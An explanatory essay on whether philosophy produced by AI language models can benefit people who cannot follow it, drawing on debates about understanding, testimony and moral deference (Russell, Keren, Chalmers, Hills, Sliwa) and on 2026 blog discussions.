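# Whether AI-generated philosophy can benefit people who cannot understand it

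## What it means to benefit from something one does not understand

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write philosophical arguments, raise objections to them and reply to those objections. Philosophers disagree about whether such work could benefit people who cannot follow it. The disagreement is partly about AI, but also about what philosophy is for and how much it resembles the many other things people use every day without understanding.

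The usual contrast is with medicine. An antibiotic can clear an infection whether or not the patient knows anything about bacteria. If the same patient receives a sound argument about free will but cannot follow any of it, the benefit is much less obvious. The patient may gain a true belief by taking the conclusion on trust, but many philosophers would say that nobody reads philosophy to get true beliefs that way.

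In 2026 philosophers argued over this contrast. Dan Kaufman, in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, a post on the blog Leiter Reports, complained that colleagues who favour AI keep asking whether anyone would care how researchers found a cure for cancer, so long as it worked. He thinks the comparison fails because philosophy's long disputes will never end in a stock of agreed truths. Patrick Lin had objected to the same comparison a month earlier, in the comments under Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), because philosophy seldom has an answer anyone can verify. Matthew Braham took the other side in the same discussion. He suggested that an AI's work would be worth reading if it proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was then still open, or convincingly explained why brain activity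 comes with conscious experience.

The condition "so long as it worked" is important, and it takes some effort to define even for cancer, as the magazine The Argument pointed out in June 2026. Nearly all patients with localized breast cancer are alive after five years, against about 33% of those whose cancer has spread, so a test that caught more tumours early would by that measure already be a good part of a cure. Whatever the measure, people can count survivors without knowing how a treatment acts. In the cancer case, then, the patient does not have to understand the drug, and outsiders can tell whether it works. These two conditions do not always occur together. A philosophical answer might help people who cannot follow it even though nobody can tell whether it is right.

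### Knowing, understanding and trusting

Knowing that something is so means having a true, well-founded belief, which can be very easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) notes that a glance out of the window is enough to know that it is raining. The person at the window may have no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding why is harder. People understand why a claim holds when they grasp the reasons for it well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and see what would change if the reasons changed. A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of a model they have never opened and predict how changing one part will affect the others.

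Learning the cause of something may not be enough to understand why it happened. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* sets out a prominent view, with roots in Aristotle, on which a person who knows that an eclipse occurred comes to understand why it occurred by learning its cause. If that were sufficient, a reliable informant could convey understanding in a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example of Duncan Pritchard's that casts doubt on this. Someone who hears from a good source that the moon's gravity makes the tides rise and fall knows the cause, Pritchard allows, but would naturally go on to ask how the moon does it. Alison Hills gives a moral example: a person can accept on someone else's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the two are connected. The stricter notion of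 understanding is the useful one for AI-written philosophy, because a chatbot can supply a reason as easily as a bare conclusion, and a reader can believe both without being able to do anything further with them.

People can still gain understanding through conversation. If a colleague arrives late and says "traffic", the listener understands at once, because they already know how roads and meetings work. When a teacher explains type II diabetes, the students have less background knowledge to build on, and some will learn the facts without understanding them.

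Someone believes something on testimony when they believe it because a person or machine told them. A traveller who learns from a clerk that the next train arrives at 4:15 knows it by testimony. Deference is believing or acting on an answer because a trusted source gave it, without judging the reasons oneself. A homeowner who pays for new wiring because the electrician calls the old wiring dangerous is deferring, but one who asks to see the scorch marks has started to judge the reasons. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal for large-scale deference to superintelligent AIs on philosophical questions whose answers nobody can verify.

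A result is opaque if no available human can follow the reasons supporting it, though there may be another way to check that it is correct. Something close to this happens in chess when an engine recommends an odd pawn move and players keep winning with it, even though the strongest player in the club cannot explain its purpose.

### Four ways of not understanding

The most complete failure of understanding is not grasping the conclusion at all. A reader who cannot tell what a sentence means cannot believe the claim it expresses, however much they trust its source. At best they can believe that the sentence is true, which gives them little to act on.

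More often, a person understands the conclusion but not the reasons for it. Everybody knows roughly what it would mean for fish to feel pain, but very few people could assess the relevant anatomy or theories of consciousness. The rest can still accept the conclusion on trust and change what they do as a result.

A person can also follow every step of an argument without understanding the whole. A student may agree that each line of a proof follows and still have no idea why the theorem is true or which assumption was essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one account on which understanding resembles a map with moving parts, because it lets a person anticipate how a change in one place will affect others. Agreeing with each step does not give a person that ability. People are also poor at noticing when they lack understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil argues that we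 often believe we understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when our explanations are badly wrong.

Some people lack only the time or training to understand something. A patient who takes an antibiotic without knowing how it works could have studied pharmacology. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, an essay about what automation might take from human life, the philosopher Harvey Lederman says he cannot follow all the details of the best work of his day but understands enough to feel part of the joint effort. Such a person is much better placed than a creature that could never form the necessary concepts, because other people can follow the work now and the person may catch up later.

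All of this assumes that the text contains something to understand. A commenter at Daily Nous, writing as Meme, gave half-written papers to Claude and could not always follow its reasoning. Meme would have assumed that a hard passage by a human author was coherent and worth the struggle, but lacked that confidence with Claude. A reader in this position does not know why they cannot follow the text, or even whether the fault is theirs.

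### Whose understanding

A chemist makes a drug, a doctor prescribes it and a patient takes it, and each of them may or may not understand it. AI-written philosophy similarly involves a producer, an expert who passes the result on, and someone who benefits. If language models understand nothing, as many of their critics hold, the producer may not understand the philosophy at all.

Some people think the producer's understanding never mattered to anyone else. In an exchange on the academic-writing blog Inframethodology (2026), Kodsi defended the view that academic writing exists to put claims and arguments into circulation, and added, "What matters is the research, not the researcher." Chicken-sexers are an example in favour of this view. They can know a chick's sex without being able to say how they know it, and the farmer still gets the right birds.

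In the comments under Kaufman's post, David Wallace asked whether the value of *Elbow Room*, Daniel Dennett's book on free will, lies mostly in its influence on readers, few of whom had much to do with Dennett, or in the process by which Dennett came to write it. Another commenter, Mitchell-Yellin, replied that this confuses a work's value to its author with its value to its readers. An author may lose something by leaving the thinking to an AI while a reader of the finished text loses nothing, so an author who sees a loss and a reader who sees none need not be disagreeing.

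The classicist and philosopher Myles Burnyeat observed that expressing knowledge often imparts it to the hearer, while expressing understanding normally does not. A philosopher who had mastered an AI's argument might therefore be able to vouch for it and correct it, but still fail to get anyone else to see why it works.

### Taking one person's understanding away

One way to tell whether a benefit depends on a particular person's understanding is to remove that understanding, keep the result the same, and see whether the benefit remains. If the person is the recipient, a benefit that remains is a benefit without understanding, and one that disappears is a benefit through understanding. If the person is the expert or the producer, the test shows whether the recipient was relying on that person's understanding. The result has to stay the same because people who understand less tend to make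 worse things, and one could easily mistake the effect of lower quality for the effect of lost understanding.

According to Lederman, a discovery can bring about joy for the discoverer, understanding, and the solution of a practical problem. Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin saved a great many people who had no share in the joy or the understanding. Similarly, a painkiller relieves a headache even if neither the patient nor the chemist understands how it works, and doctors used many drugs long before anyone could explain them. The tablet works just as well when it comes from a doctor who knows only the recommended dose, but that doctor will be slow to guess what happens when the patient has a bad liver or takes something else as well.

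Drivers need to know nothing about a bridge, and it would make no difference to tonight's traffic if the design had come out of a program that nobody could follow. Twenty years on it might. Lorries get heavier, a cable corrodes, and the council wants to add a lane. Somebody then has to see what would change if the loads changed, and an engineer with an opaque design cannot do that. So the drivers' safety comes to depend on understanding that they do not have themselves. (They could ask the program again, if it is still running and still reliable.)

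Suppose an AI concludes, correctly, that fish feel pain. A fishing authority that trusts this conclusion might require crews to stun their catch before killing it. The main beneficiaries would be the fish, who understand nothing about the matter, and the rule would spare them pain even if the officials did not grasp the reasons for it. But officials who have only the conclusion cannot tell whether it also applies to shrimp. The officials may not have gained anything themselves, either. Philosophers often find it odd to settle a moral question, such as whether eating meat is wrong, on another person's word. One explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people want to understand such questions, and testimony does not easily give them that understanding. The example also depends heavily on the supposition that the AI is right, since nothing like counting survivors is available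 to check its conclusion.

Proofs are much easier to check. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step of a formally written proof, can establish that a theorem is true even if no mathematician has followed the argument. People can then use the theorem in other work, but without understanding the proof they may miss ideas for the next problem. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher commenting at Daily Nous, had heard that AI proofs are worse than human ones at producing ideas that others can reuse, though he was not sure this was accurate. He also passed on an estimate from someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen appeared to contain correct proofs of open problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading, partly because many of the others were badly written. Braham answered that mathematicians would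 take up even an ugly proof at once and try to make it readable. If he is right, they would value the result itself but would also want a proof they could understand.

The argument about free will is the hardest of these cases. Suppose it is sound and concludes that people are sometimes responsible for what they do even if earlier causes settled every choice. A reader who cannot follow it but trusts the source may be relieved to hear that praise and blame are not a mistake. They can feel this relief without understanding the argument, just as they can get relief from a headache without understanding the treatment. But a bad argument they trusted equally would relieve them just as much, so this benefit doesn't require the argument to be right. The truth of the belief does depend on the argument being right, as do any decisions that go better because of it. For example, a judge might sentence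 more fairly. A reader who cannot follow the argument also cannot answer someone who denies the conclusion, work out what it implies for an addict or a child, or notice if the argument rests on a premise they would reject.

A text would be the same, word for word, even if its producer did not understand it. Wallace concluded that if the value of a book like Dennett's *Elbow Room* lies mostly in its influence on readers and later discussion, then whether AIs can do philosophy depends on whether they can produce texts that good. Wallace thought they definitely could not yet do so. But the readers of *Elbow Room* benefited by following its reasoning, which leaves open what an equally good text would be worth to people who could only take its conclusion on trust.

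## Whether philosophy aims at understanding or at true answers

Many philosophers would say that a book as good as *Elbow Room* is worth very little to a person who can only take its conclusion on trust. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Philosophy is valuable for the understanding it gives people.
2. An opaque result gives people no understanding.
3. So an opaque philosophical result lacks the value that philosophy has.

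A philosophical result that people can't understand is worthless to them if understanding is the only thing philosophy has to offer. If understanding is merely the best thing it offers, they might still be glad of whatever else they got.

People who see philosophy as a search for important truths reject the first premise, and those who think it collects small results about which views fit together more or less reject it too. Kaufman would accept the conclusion for a different reason, since he thinks philosophy needs a human voice behind it as well as a reader who understands it. One recent theory of philosophical progress leaves a way to deny the second premise, probably by accident, although the premise looks safe because nobody can follow the grounds of an opaque result.

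### Russell's contrast with science

Bertrand Russell compared philosophy with physical science in *The Value of Philosophy*, the last chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He wrote that inventions make physical science useful to countless people who are "wholly ignorant of it". He thought philosophy was not useful in this way, and that if it benefits people who never study it, it does so indirectly, by changing the lives of those who do.

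Russell also wrote in the same chapter that philosophy, "like all other studies, aims primarily at knowledge", which complicates his support for the first line. He conceded that it had obtained very little. This is partly because people stop calling a question philosophical once they can answer it definitely, as they did with questions about the heavens and later about the mind. He thought other questions, such as whether consciousness is a permanent part of the universe or a passing accident on one small planet, would stay insoluble unless the powers of the human intellect became "of quite a different order from what they are now".

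Since the answers could not be had, he found the value of philosophy in how its questions affect the person who studies them. Such a person learns that the common sense of their own age and country is not the only possibility, and comes to care about more than their family, friends and private interests.

If a machine could answer Russell's questions, he could no longer say that philosophy must do without answers. But a person who accepted the machine's answers unexamined would still gain none of the freedom from prejudice that Russell valued. They would have acquired more convictions "without the co-operation or consent" of their own reason, which is how he described people with no philosophy at all.

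Russell's chapter also suggests that what philosophers aim at may differ from what is good about doing philosophy. An angler is trying to catch fish but may get most of the good of the day from being at the river. Being handed a fish would achieve the angler's aim but provide little of that good. Similarly, a philosopher could accept that philosophy aims at true answers and still doubt that being given one would be worth much. But even people who value philosophy mainly for the activity may sometimes need the answers, just as an angler who enjoys the river may sometimes need the fish for food.

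### Whether understanding is worth more than knowledge

Philosophers who study knowledge have their own reasons for valuing understanding. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a guide with only a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get travellers there as well as a guide who knows the road, and philosophers have since asked what knowledge adds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Kvanvig answers that knowledge has no special value beyond that of its parts, such as truth and justification, but that understanding does. Duncan Pritchard holds that understanding is always an achievement of the person who has it, while knowledge need not be. A visitor who asks the way to the station and gets a correct answer owes that knowledge almost entirely to the local who gave it.

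Catherine Elgin argues that understanding does not depend strictly on truth. Arnon Keren, in *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy*, uses her example of Copernicus, who wrongly thought that the Earth travels round the sun in a circle. Elgin says his account was still a major advance in understanding over Ptolemy's. If she is right, a theory can greatly improve people's understanding even if its central claim is false, which is encouraging for philosophy because it has so few agreed truths.

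These arguments put understanding above knowledge, but knowledge without understanding can still be worth having, since the visitor still wants to find the station. The arguments also apply as much to chemistry as to philosophy, so they can't explain why people happily accept a cure nobody understands but feel cheated by a proof of free will nobody understands. Explaining that difference requires a reason to think that philosophy in particular is a search for understanding.

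### Two societies of philosophers

In "Understanding Philosophy" (2022), Hannon and Nguyen argue that if philosophy has a primary aim, it is understanding, and that this best explains several odd things about the profession. Keren, who largely agrees, mentions two of their puzzles, one about philosophical testimony and one about hiring committees. A department will often hire someone whose main thesis most of its members reject, which would be strange if they were trying to collect true answers.

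Keren's own case begins with a thought experiment in which scientists discover a pattern of brain activity. Whenever it occurs while someone is considering a philosophical claim, the claim is true. The scientists scan a person who is considering moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts regardless of what anyone thinks about them, and the pattern appears. The scientists now have very strong evidence that moral realism is true, but they don't know why it is true.

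A philosopher may then join one of two societies. Members of the Association of Really Good Familiar Philosophy use thought experiments, arguments and conceptual analysis, which improve their understanding of the problems but probably won't tell them the answers. Members of the Association of Really Good Opaque Philosophy learn the answers from evidence like the brain scans. They hear no other kind of argument, and they don't use what they learn to work out why the answers are right. Keren would join the familiar society, and so would most of the philosophers who have responded to him, though he admits he hasn't tested this rigorously. He concludes that philosophers mainly want understanding.

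A language model with a perfect record could replace the scanner in Keren's example without changing it. But a choice between two memberships is a poor measure of what an answer is worth, because somebody who joined the familiar society might still want to read the other society's bulletin. Keren also rules out looking for the reasons behind a known answer, which is the most natural thing to do with one. And the people he asked had already chosen to spend their working lives on arguments, so their preferences are a poor guide to what someone who just needs an answer would choose. Philosophers may be the right people to ask about the primary goal of philosophy, which is all that Keren is arguing about, but they are less obviously the right people to ask whether a fishing authority should want to know if fish feel pain.

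It is also hard to see how anyone would discover that the pattern was reliable. Scientists would need philosophical claims that they already knew to be true, and would then have to assume that the pattern worked equally well for unsettled questions. Keren replies that his opponents have no right to call the case incoherent, because they agree that philosophers occasionally find answers. That is fair, but a few answers to easy questions would give little reason to trust the scanner about free will.

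Keren's stronger evidence comes from how philosophers use arguments. His main opponent, David Chalmers, observes that most philosophy puts forward theses as true and argues for them, which suggests that philosophers are after the truth. Keren answers that arguments also explain. Mathematicians often re-prove known theorems, which makes little sense if they only want to know which theorems are true. (The mathematician William Thurston likewise thought that people want understanding from a proof.) Philosophers similarly devote great care to arguments for conclusions that almost everyone already accepted.

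Peter van Inwagen proposes that a philosophical argument succeeds if, under ideal conditions, it could convert an audience of ideal agnostics while an ideal opponent argued back. An appeal to the brain scans would easily pass this test. Keren thinks it clearly would not be a successful philosophical argument, because it would not help us understand the problem. Someone who cared only about truth could reply that it was a successful argument of some other kind, but they would have trouble explaining why philosophers keep arguing for things that nobody doubts.

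Keren also reports a survey by David Bourget and Chalmers suggesting that a majority of philosophers accept or lean towards the view that understanding is philosophy's primary goal.

### Progress for people other than philosophers

Dellsén, Lawler and Norton (2021) noted in *Thinking about Progress* that estimates of philosophy's progress range from none to answers to all the big questions. They thought these estimates hard to compare because people make such different assumptions about what progress would be. In *What Is Philosophical Progress?*, they and Tina Firing later proposed a definition with the public in mind, that philosophy makes progress on a topic to the extent that philosophical research puts people in a position to understand it better.

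They define understanding as a kind of map. A person understands free will to the extent that they represent accurately and fully what it depends on, what it does not depend on, and what depends on it. Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief. In the 1960s Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified true belief but seems to lack knowledge. He did not offer a correct new definition, which would have been a bigger advance, but his readers understood knowledge better because they could now see that it depends on something more.

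The words "in a position to" are there because of a story by the philosopher Alexander Bird. A scientist, Dr N., publishes a discovery in a little-read journal and dies. Everyone who read the paper also dies or forgets it. Years later Professor O. searches an index, finds the paper and uses it in research that becomes widely known. Dellsén and colleagues think it would be silly to say that the field went backwards while nobody had the discovery in mind, since anyone could have looked it up.

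They also think that what counts is the understanding available to people in general. If a few philosophers came to understand what parents owe their children and told nobody, only the philosophers and "perhaps their better-cared-for children" would benefit. Such progress would hardly justify public money.

It follows that an AI could make philosophical progress without understanding anything, so long as it published work that people could learn from. An opaque proof would seem to make no progress. The authors acknowledge some vagueness here, mentioning articles buried in a library or behind an impossibly expensive paywall. An AI's argument that only a handful of specialists could follow, after ten years of training, would be another borderline case.

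Their definition of understanding is also easy to satisfy. It requires only an accurate representation of how things depend on one another, not knowledge, justification or even outright belief. One of their examples of something to learn about free will is whether it depends on being able to do otherwise. Suppose a reliable machine reports that it does not, on grounds that nobody can follow. Anyone who accepts the report now correctly represents a dependence that they may have had wrong before. By this definition they understand free will slightly better, so the second line of the argument is false.

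This is a thin sort of understanding. The person could not explain why someone without alternatives can still have free will, or apply the point to somebody acting under hypnosis, so they have gained almost nothing in the stricter sense of understanding why. Dellsén and colleagues would probably accept this, because they say they are defining a term for a theory of progress and invite readers who dislike it to write "understanding*". So the second line holds for the strict notion and narrowly fails for theirs. Many philosophical conclusions are claims about what depends on what, and a person can learn something from them without the argument.

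### Important truths and the lack of agreement

Simon Goldstein, who published an article written by Claude in the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in July 2026, rejects the first line of the argument. He says his goal is to discover new, important truths, and he thinks using AI well increases the number that people find. Ellen Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"), asks whether philosophers who share this goal might have a duty to use AI wherever it helps. But she also raises the possibility that AI undermines a kind of research in which human thinking is central.

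Chalmers has defended the importance of truth at greater length. According to Keren, he says he does philosophy to figure out things like how mind and body are related, and suspects that most philosophers have similar motives. He agrees that understanding is worth pursuing and that philosophers now understand the issues behind the big questions much better than they did. But he regards understanding as a secondary goal, and thinks that taking comfort in it involves "a lowering of our sights".

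He measures progress by how far philosophers have converged on true answers to the big questions, and finds that they have not converged much, certainly compared with the hard sciences. Philosophers are split on whether progress has been so limited. In the survey that Keren cites, 46.6% thought that philosophy had made a little progress and 41.7% that it had made a lot.

Chalmers explains the lack of convergence by how easily philosophers can deny each other's premises. Denying a mathematical axiom or a well-replicated observation is very implausible, but an argument for a striking philosophical conclusion nearly always has some premise that an opponent can reject without much implausibility. Keren disagrees. Scientific results also depend on philosophical premises, such as that there is a world outside the mind, so if those premises were really implausible, the results would be in doubt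 too. He thinks philosophers deny plausible premises so freely because they learn what each premise was supporting and what else would have to change without it, whereas doing this would distract a physicist who has an experiment to run.

This explains well why philosophers argue with sceptics. It is less convincing about the premises that most disputes depend on, such as whether a person who could not have acted otherwise can deserve blame. Physicists don't rely on an answer to that question, and the answer may simply be uncertain, as Chalmers thinks.

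A trusted machine could produce convergence without finding a premise that nobody can deny. If everyone believed its answers and the answers were true, everyone would agree on the truth. By Chalmers' measure that would be enormous progress, even if no one could explain any of the answers. Keren would say that philosophers had reached the wrong goal, or at best one that demands too little.

A commenter on Kaufman's post suggested a less drastic way for AI to help. In the commenter's view, much philosophical research is mediocre, and some dissent is clever contrarianism that brings social rewards. If an AI learned to recognise weak work and steered people towards the best, they might converge on the truth while still following the arguments themselves. The commenter saw no evidence yet that AI systems avoid such mediocrity and contrarianism, and suspected that they produce both at least as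 easily as people do.

### The exchange under Kaufman's post

These disagreements came up again, more heatedly, in the replies to Kaufman in August 2026. He complained about people who want a "pile of truths" because he sees philosophy as "much more like literature" than like a science. In his view, a philosopher's work expresses a time and place, an outlook and a voice, as well as ideas about its subject, so it matters where the ideas came from and how the author put them. He added that beauty, obligation and virtue involve human feelings and perceptions, which he thinks language models lack, and that talking with other philosophers is an essential part of the work. He was dismayed that people in well-staffed departments would rather sit alone with a chatbot.

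If Kaufman is right, the problem with AI philosophy has little to do with whether people can understand it. Even a lucid paper by Claude would not come out of anyone's life. But the comparison with literature also partly supports the argument about opaque results. Nobody gets much from a novel in a language they can't read, however good it is, and nobody would accept its last sentence as a substitute. The comparison suits Montaigne and Nietzsche, both among Kaufman's examples, much better than it suits logic. One commenter thought his description did not fit formal philosophy at all, because logicians and some metaphysicians prove things.

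Wallace thought a selection effect had misled Kaufman. Philosophy once included the questions of whether matter consists of atoms, whether the complexity of living things requires a designer, and whether the universe had a beginning. There has been huge and irreversible progress on all of these, and they have mostly left philosophy and become specialised subjects. Russell had said much the same about astronomy and psychology. Wallace also suggested, more tentatively, that the rejection of slavery is among the truths philosophy has accumulated. Nobody answered his scientific examples, but someone objected to the one about slavery, saying that they would not credit philosophers with it and that a moral consensus can collapse quickly, as recent politics shows.

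Those examples also weaken Russell's claim that science helps the ignorant and philosophy does not. The answer to the old question about atoms has helped billions of people who know no chemistry. If it still counted as philosophy, it would show that philosophy can benefit people who do not understand it. Philosophy seems useful only to its students partly because people reclassify its useful answers as belonging to other fields. A machine that settled how brain activity produces consciousness might start a new science in the same way. People would benefit from the resulting treatments, but nobody would count them among the benefits of philosophy.

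Galen Strawson liked Kaufman's post but denied that it was a virtue in philosophy to keep "flogging dead horses back to life" (roughly his words). Dennett recommended studying the history of philosophy for its tempting mistakes. Strawson thought it also contains people who got right what philosophers now get wrong. This is a reason not to judge by present agreement, but it assumes that there is something to get right.

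Wallace later asked whether the value of a book like *Elbow Room* lies in the product or the process, and agreed that talk of a pile of truths was unhelpful. He guessed, with little confidence, that AI would not match such a book any time soon. He also thought Kaufman was not very humble for someone recommending humility, since the post depended on several contested claims about minds and philosophy. Kaufman replied that if philosophy consists of controversies that never end, being controversial is no objection to a view of philosophy. He also said he had never denied that philosophy makes progress, only that it makes the sort many philosophers suppose.

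Mitchell-Yellin's distinction between value to the author and value to the reader fits with his earlier comment. He said that even if philosophy aims at important truths, it doesn't follow that philosophers should leave the work to AI, because coming to understand something through their own effort, or with others, may be worth more to them than the time saved.

Neither distinction quite covers a result that people can't understand. A book that nobody could follow might influence people through its conclusion and reputation, but there would be nothing else in it for them to discuss. Mitchell-Yellin's reader still engages with the work, so his two questions don't cover someone who has only heard what the book concludes.

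### Small results in bulk

Near the end of the thread, another commenter offered Kaufman a dilemma. If there are no philosophical truths, it is hard to see why philosophy matters, except as a good game like chess or sudoku. If there are some, it is hard to see why an AI that did philosophy faster and better than the best humans would not help people find them.

The commenter did not expect AI to settle the big questions, since people begin from different assumptions and more than one set may lead to a consistent and plausible view. They had smaller truths in mind, such as that a big view has an unexpected consequence or that two small views are incompatible. A finished philosophy would then look like a family of logical systems, and people could see what follows from each starting point and choose for themselves.

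A machine would be useful here because there are too many possible sets of answers for a human to inspect, even after many have been ruled out. The survey by Bourget and Chalmers included thirty central questions. If each had only two possible answers, there would be 2³⁰ complete sets of answers, or about 1.07 billion. A result of the form "if you accept P, you must accept Q" eliminates every set that combines P with the denial of Q, which is a quarter of them. Ten such results, with no question appearing in more than one, would leave about 60 million sets. A computer could inspect these and go on looking for further results.

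A.B. Jimenez-Cordero made a similar proposal in the same thread. Philosophers may not know which theory of the mind is true, but they have learned what is wrong with many such theories. For example, Hilary Putnam's imaginary Super-Spartans, who feel pain but never show it, are a problem for behaviourism, which explains mental states through behaviour. Much philosophical work consists of testing a view against objections, then testing variants of the view against those objections. Jimenez-Cordero called this "combinatorial mapping" and expected AI to excel at it, because the main difficulty is the number of combinations.

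Chalmers accepts that philosophers have converged on many conditional results, but thinks these are less significant than answers to the big questions. Dellsén and colleagues say that a conditional thesis may not immediately help people understand anything, although it can lead to later work that does. Both assessments seem right for most conditional results, but a few would matter a great deal to the people whose views they concern.

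A conditional result can also be useful to someone who does not understand it. Suppose a philosopher accepts P and rejects Q, then learns from a reliable machine that P implies Q. The philosopher now knows that they have made a mistake. If someone can write the claims in a formal language, a proof assistant can check the inference, so the philosopher need not trust the machine that found it. But the philosopher still has to decide whether to give up P or accept Q, and it is hard to do that sensibly without seeing how P leads to Q. The proof may use another assumption that they would rather reject.

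In the University of Leeds' *What is the point of philosophy?*, Helen Beebee describes equilibrism, the view that philosophers can work out which theories are viable but have no hope of learning which one is true. She and Ylwa Sjölin-Wirling argue that this work is still useful because it gives us a grasp of the rival theories, what motivates each, and their strengths and weaknesses. That grasp amounts to an understanding of the subject that does not require finding the truth. Dellsén and colleagues object that, on such a view, philosophers could count as making progress while their theories became less accurate. A wildly wrong theory of justice will not help anyone make a society more just, even if it is coherent.

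Beebee answers the half of the dilemma that says philosophy is pointless without truths, or at least without true answers to its big questions. Her answer offers little to anyone who hopes to benefit from a machine's map without studying it, because the benefit she describes goes to people who grasp the theories. As for the other half, AI might well help people find truths, as the commenter says. Keren could agree, but he would add that a list of truths is not mainly what philosophers want.

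### A true answer with nothing attached

Suppose somebody has worried for years about whether people have free will, and a machine that is always right tells them that people do, but gives no reasons that anyone can follow. The person may not know what they have learned, because some philosophers use "free will" to mean the ability to do otherwise, and others use it to mean whatever control a person needs in order to deserve blame. A more specific answer would help more, for example that people can deserve blame even if earlier causes settled everything they did. But the person would have to understand the question fairly well to ask for that answer, or to see how it differed from the alternatives.

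An answer without an explanation can be worth having when a person mainly wants to know how things are. The family of a missing soldier want to know whether he is alive, and an explanation can wait. Some philosophical questions are similar. A woman whose husband lies unresponsive in hospital may care whether he is conscious and not at all about theories of consciousness. Somebody who fears that nothing they do is up to them may feel similarly about free will. These people want relief, but they also want the answer to be true.

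Other people who ask whether we have free will want to know how choices could be free in a world of causes, and a "yes" does not tell them. Understanding may matter more for moral questions than for most others, if Alison Hills is right that people need to grasp the reasons for a moral claim and not just accept it. Even so, it would be odd for someone who wants an explanation to refuse the answer, since it would at least tell them which arguments had to contain a mistake. A philosopher who had spent thirty years defending the opposite view would surely want to be told, and would then want to know where their argument had gone wrong.

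## Acting on philosophical answers taken on trust

People sometimes need a philosophical answer to decide how to act, as when a fishing authority sets rules for how crews may kill their catch or a family decides whether to cook meat. If eating meat is wrong and a woman gives it up because a friend says so, any animals she spares fare as well as if she had worked it out herself.

So it is hard to maintain, at least in ethics, that a result can benefit anyone only if the person who accepts it understands it. Yet philosophers often find it odd to settle an ethical question on someone's word, though few would object if the woman only asked her friend whether animals can suffer.

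### What Eleanor lacks

Alison Hills discussed the case of a woman she calls Eleanor in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), and restated her view of moral testimony in *Moral Testimony* (2013). Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but recently realised that eating it raises moral questions. Rather than think about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

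Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. She thinks Eleanor still lacks moral understanding, which means grasping why it is wrong. Suppose the reason is that eating meat supports farming that causes too much suffering. To understand this, Eleanor has to accept both the conclusion and the reason, and both have to be true. In suitable circumstances she must also be able to do six things:

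1. follow someone else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude from the facts about suffering that eating meat is wrong, or probably wrong;
4. draw a similar conclusion from similar facts, for example that it is wrong to buy eggs from caged hens, given how the hens live;
5. give the right reason when someone tells her that eating meat is wrong;
6. give the right reason when someone tells her the similar conclusion about eggs.

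People get these abilities mainly through practice. If the friend added only "because of the suffering", Eleanor might still not know what to think about eggs, or about a farm where the animals live well.

Hills doubts that the oddity comes only from the difficulty of finding a reliable moral adviser. Eleanor needs someone who is right about meat, not about everything. People who refuse to take moral claims on trust also tend to think it important to consider the matter themselves. A general worry about unreliable moral judgement cannot explain this, because it would apply to their own judgement too.

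Hills argues that moral understanding matters because it lets people judge other cases correctly and because it affects the moral worth of what they do. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives the right change only because someone said it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right, so in her view his action is right but not morally worthy. She wrote in 2009 that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass". Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* contrasts this with merely having access to a moral compass.

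However, the customer gets the right change in all three shops. If the obedient shopkeeper lacks moral worth, that is a loss only to him. The other reason matters to customers, because he may go wrong in situations his instructions don't cover. He could ask for further instructions, but only if he noticed that he needed them. Someone who does not see why short-changing people is wrong might not realise that it could also be wrong to keep quiet when a customer overpays by mistake.

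Robert Howell thinks that deference threatens virtue in a different way, because a virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together. Someone who learns from a trusted source that they should give a lot of money to the needy may know that this is right and still feel no inclination to give. This could matter to the needy as well as to the person's character, since the needy get no help if the belief doesn't lead to action. Hills answers that people are often moved by what others tell them, and that even an isolated true belief may be a first step towards a better-integrated character.

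In 2009 Hills wrote that it is "unacceptable" for adults who can think about moral questions to refuse to do so. In the later article, Hills takes the milder view that some people should practise making their own moral judgements, while others would do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told. Similarly, a temperate person would drink one glass of wine, but someone who cannot stop at one would be unwise to imitate them.

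### Two defences of deferring

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) argues that relying on others for moral beliefs is no more problematic than relying on them for other beliefs. It uses ordinary examples. A couple whose families are both contributing to their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer family for more. A girl cannot tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. The couple would like a bigger wedding and the girl would like her friends to be innocent, which could bias their judgement, so it seems sensible for them to ask someone whose judgement they trust.

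Some people are also better than others at applying a particular moral concept, and Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays. She and Hills both mention Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but recognises it only when it is blatant. Even when women explain subtler cases to him, he often can't see what they mean. Jones thinks Peter should take their word for it.

Hills distinguishes moral advice, which a person uses to guide their own reflection, from testimony, which they simply believe. Sliwa replies that further reflection may make a biased person's judgment worse. The couple, for example, could easily talk themselves back into asking for the money. She also objects that testimony can help people understand, as lectures and textbooks do in physics.

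Sliwa thinks that Eleanor's behaviour, like that of people in similar cases, seems odd because of something other than the reliance on testimony. A man on the shore who phones a friend to ask whether saving a drowning child is worth ruining his suit shouldn't need to ask, but since he does, he ought to phone. Another person asks her mother about every hard decision so that she can blame her mother afterwards. Eleanor's problem is that the ethics of eating meat is controversial, and an equally sensible friend might have told her the opposite. Sliwa compares her to someone who has bought a Monet that half the experts consider a fake and who cannot settle the matter by believing one of them.

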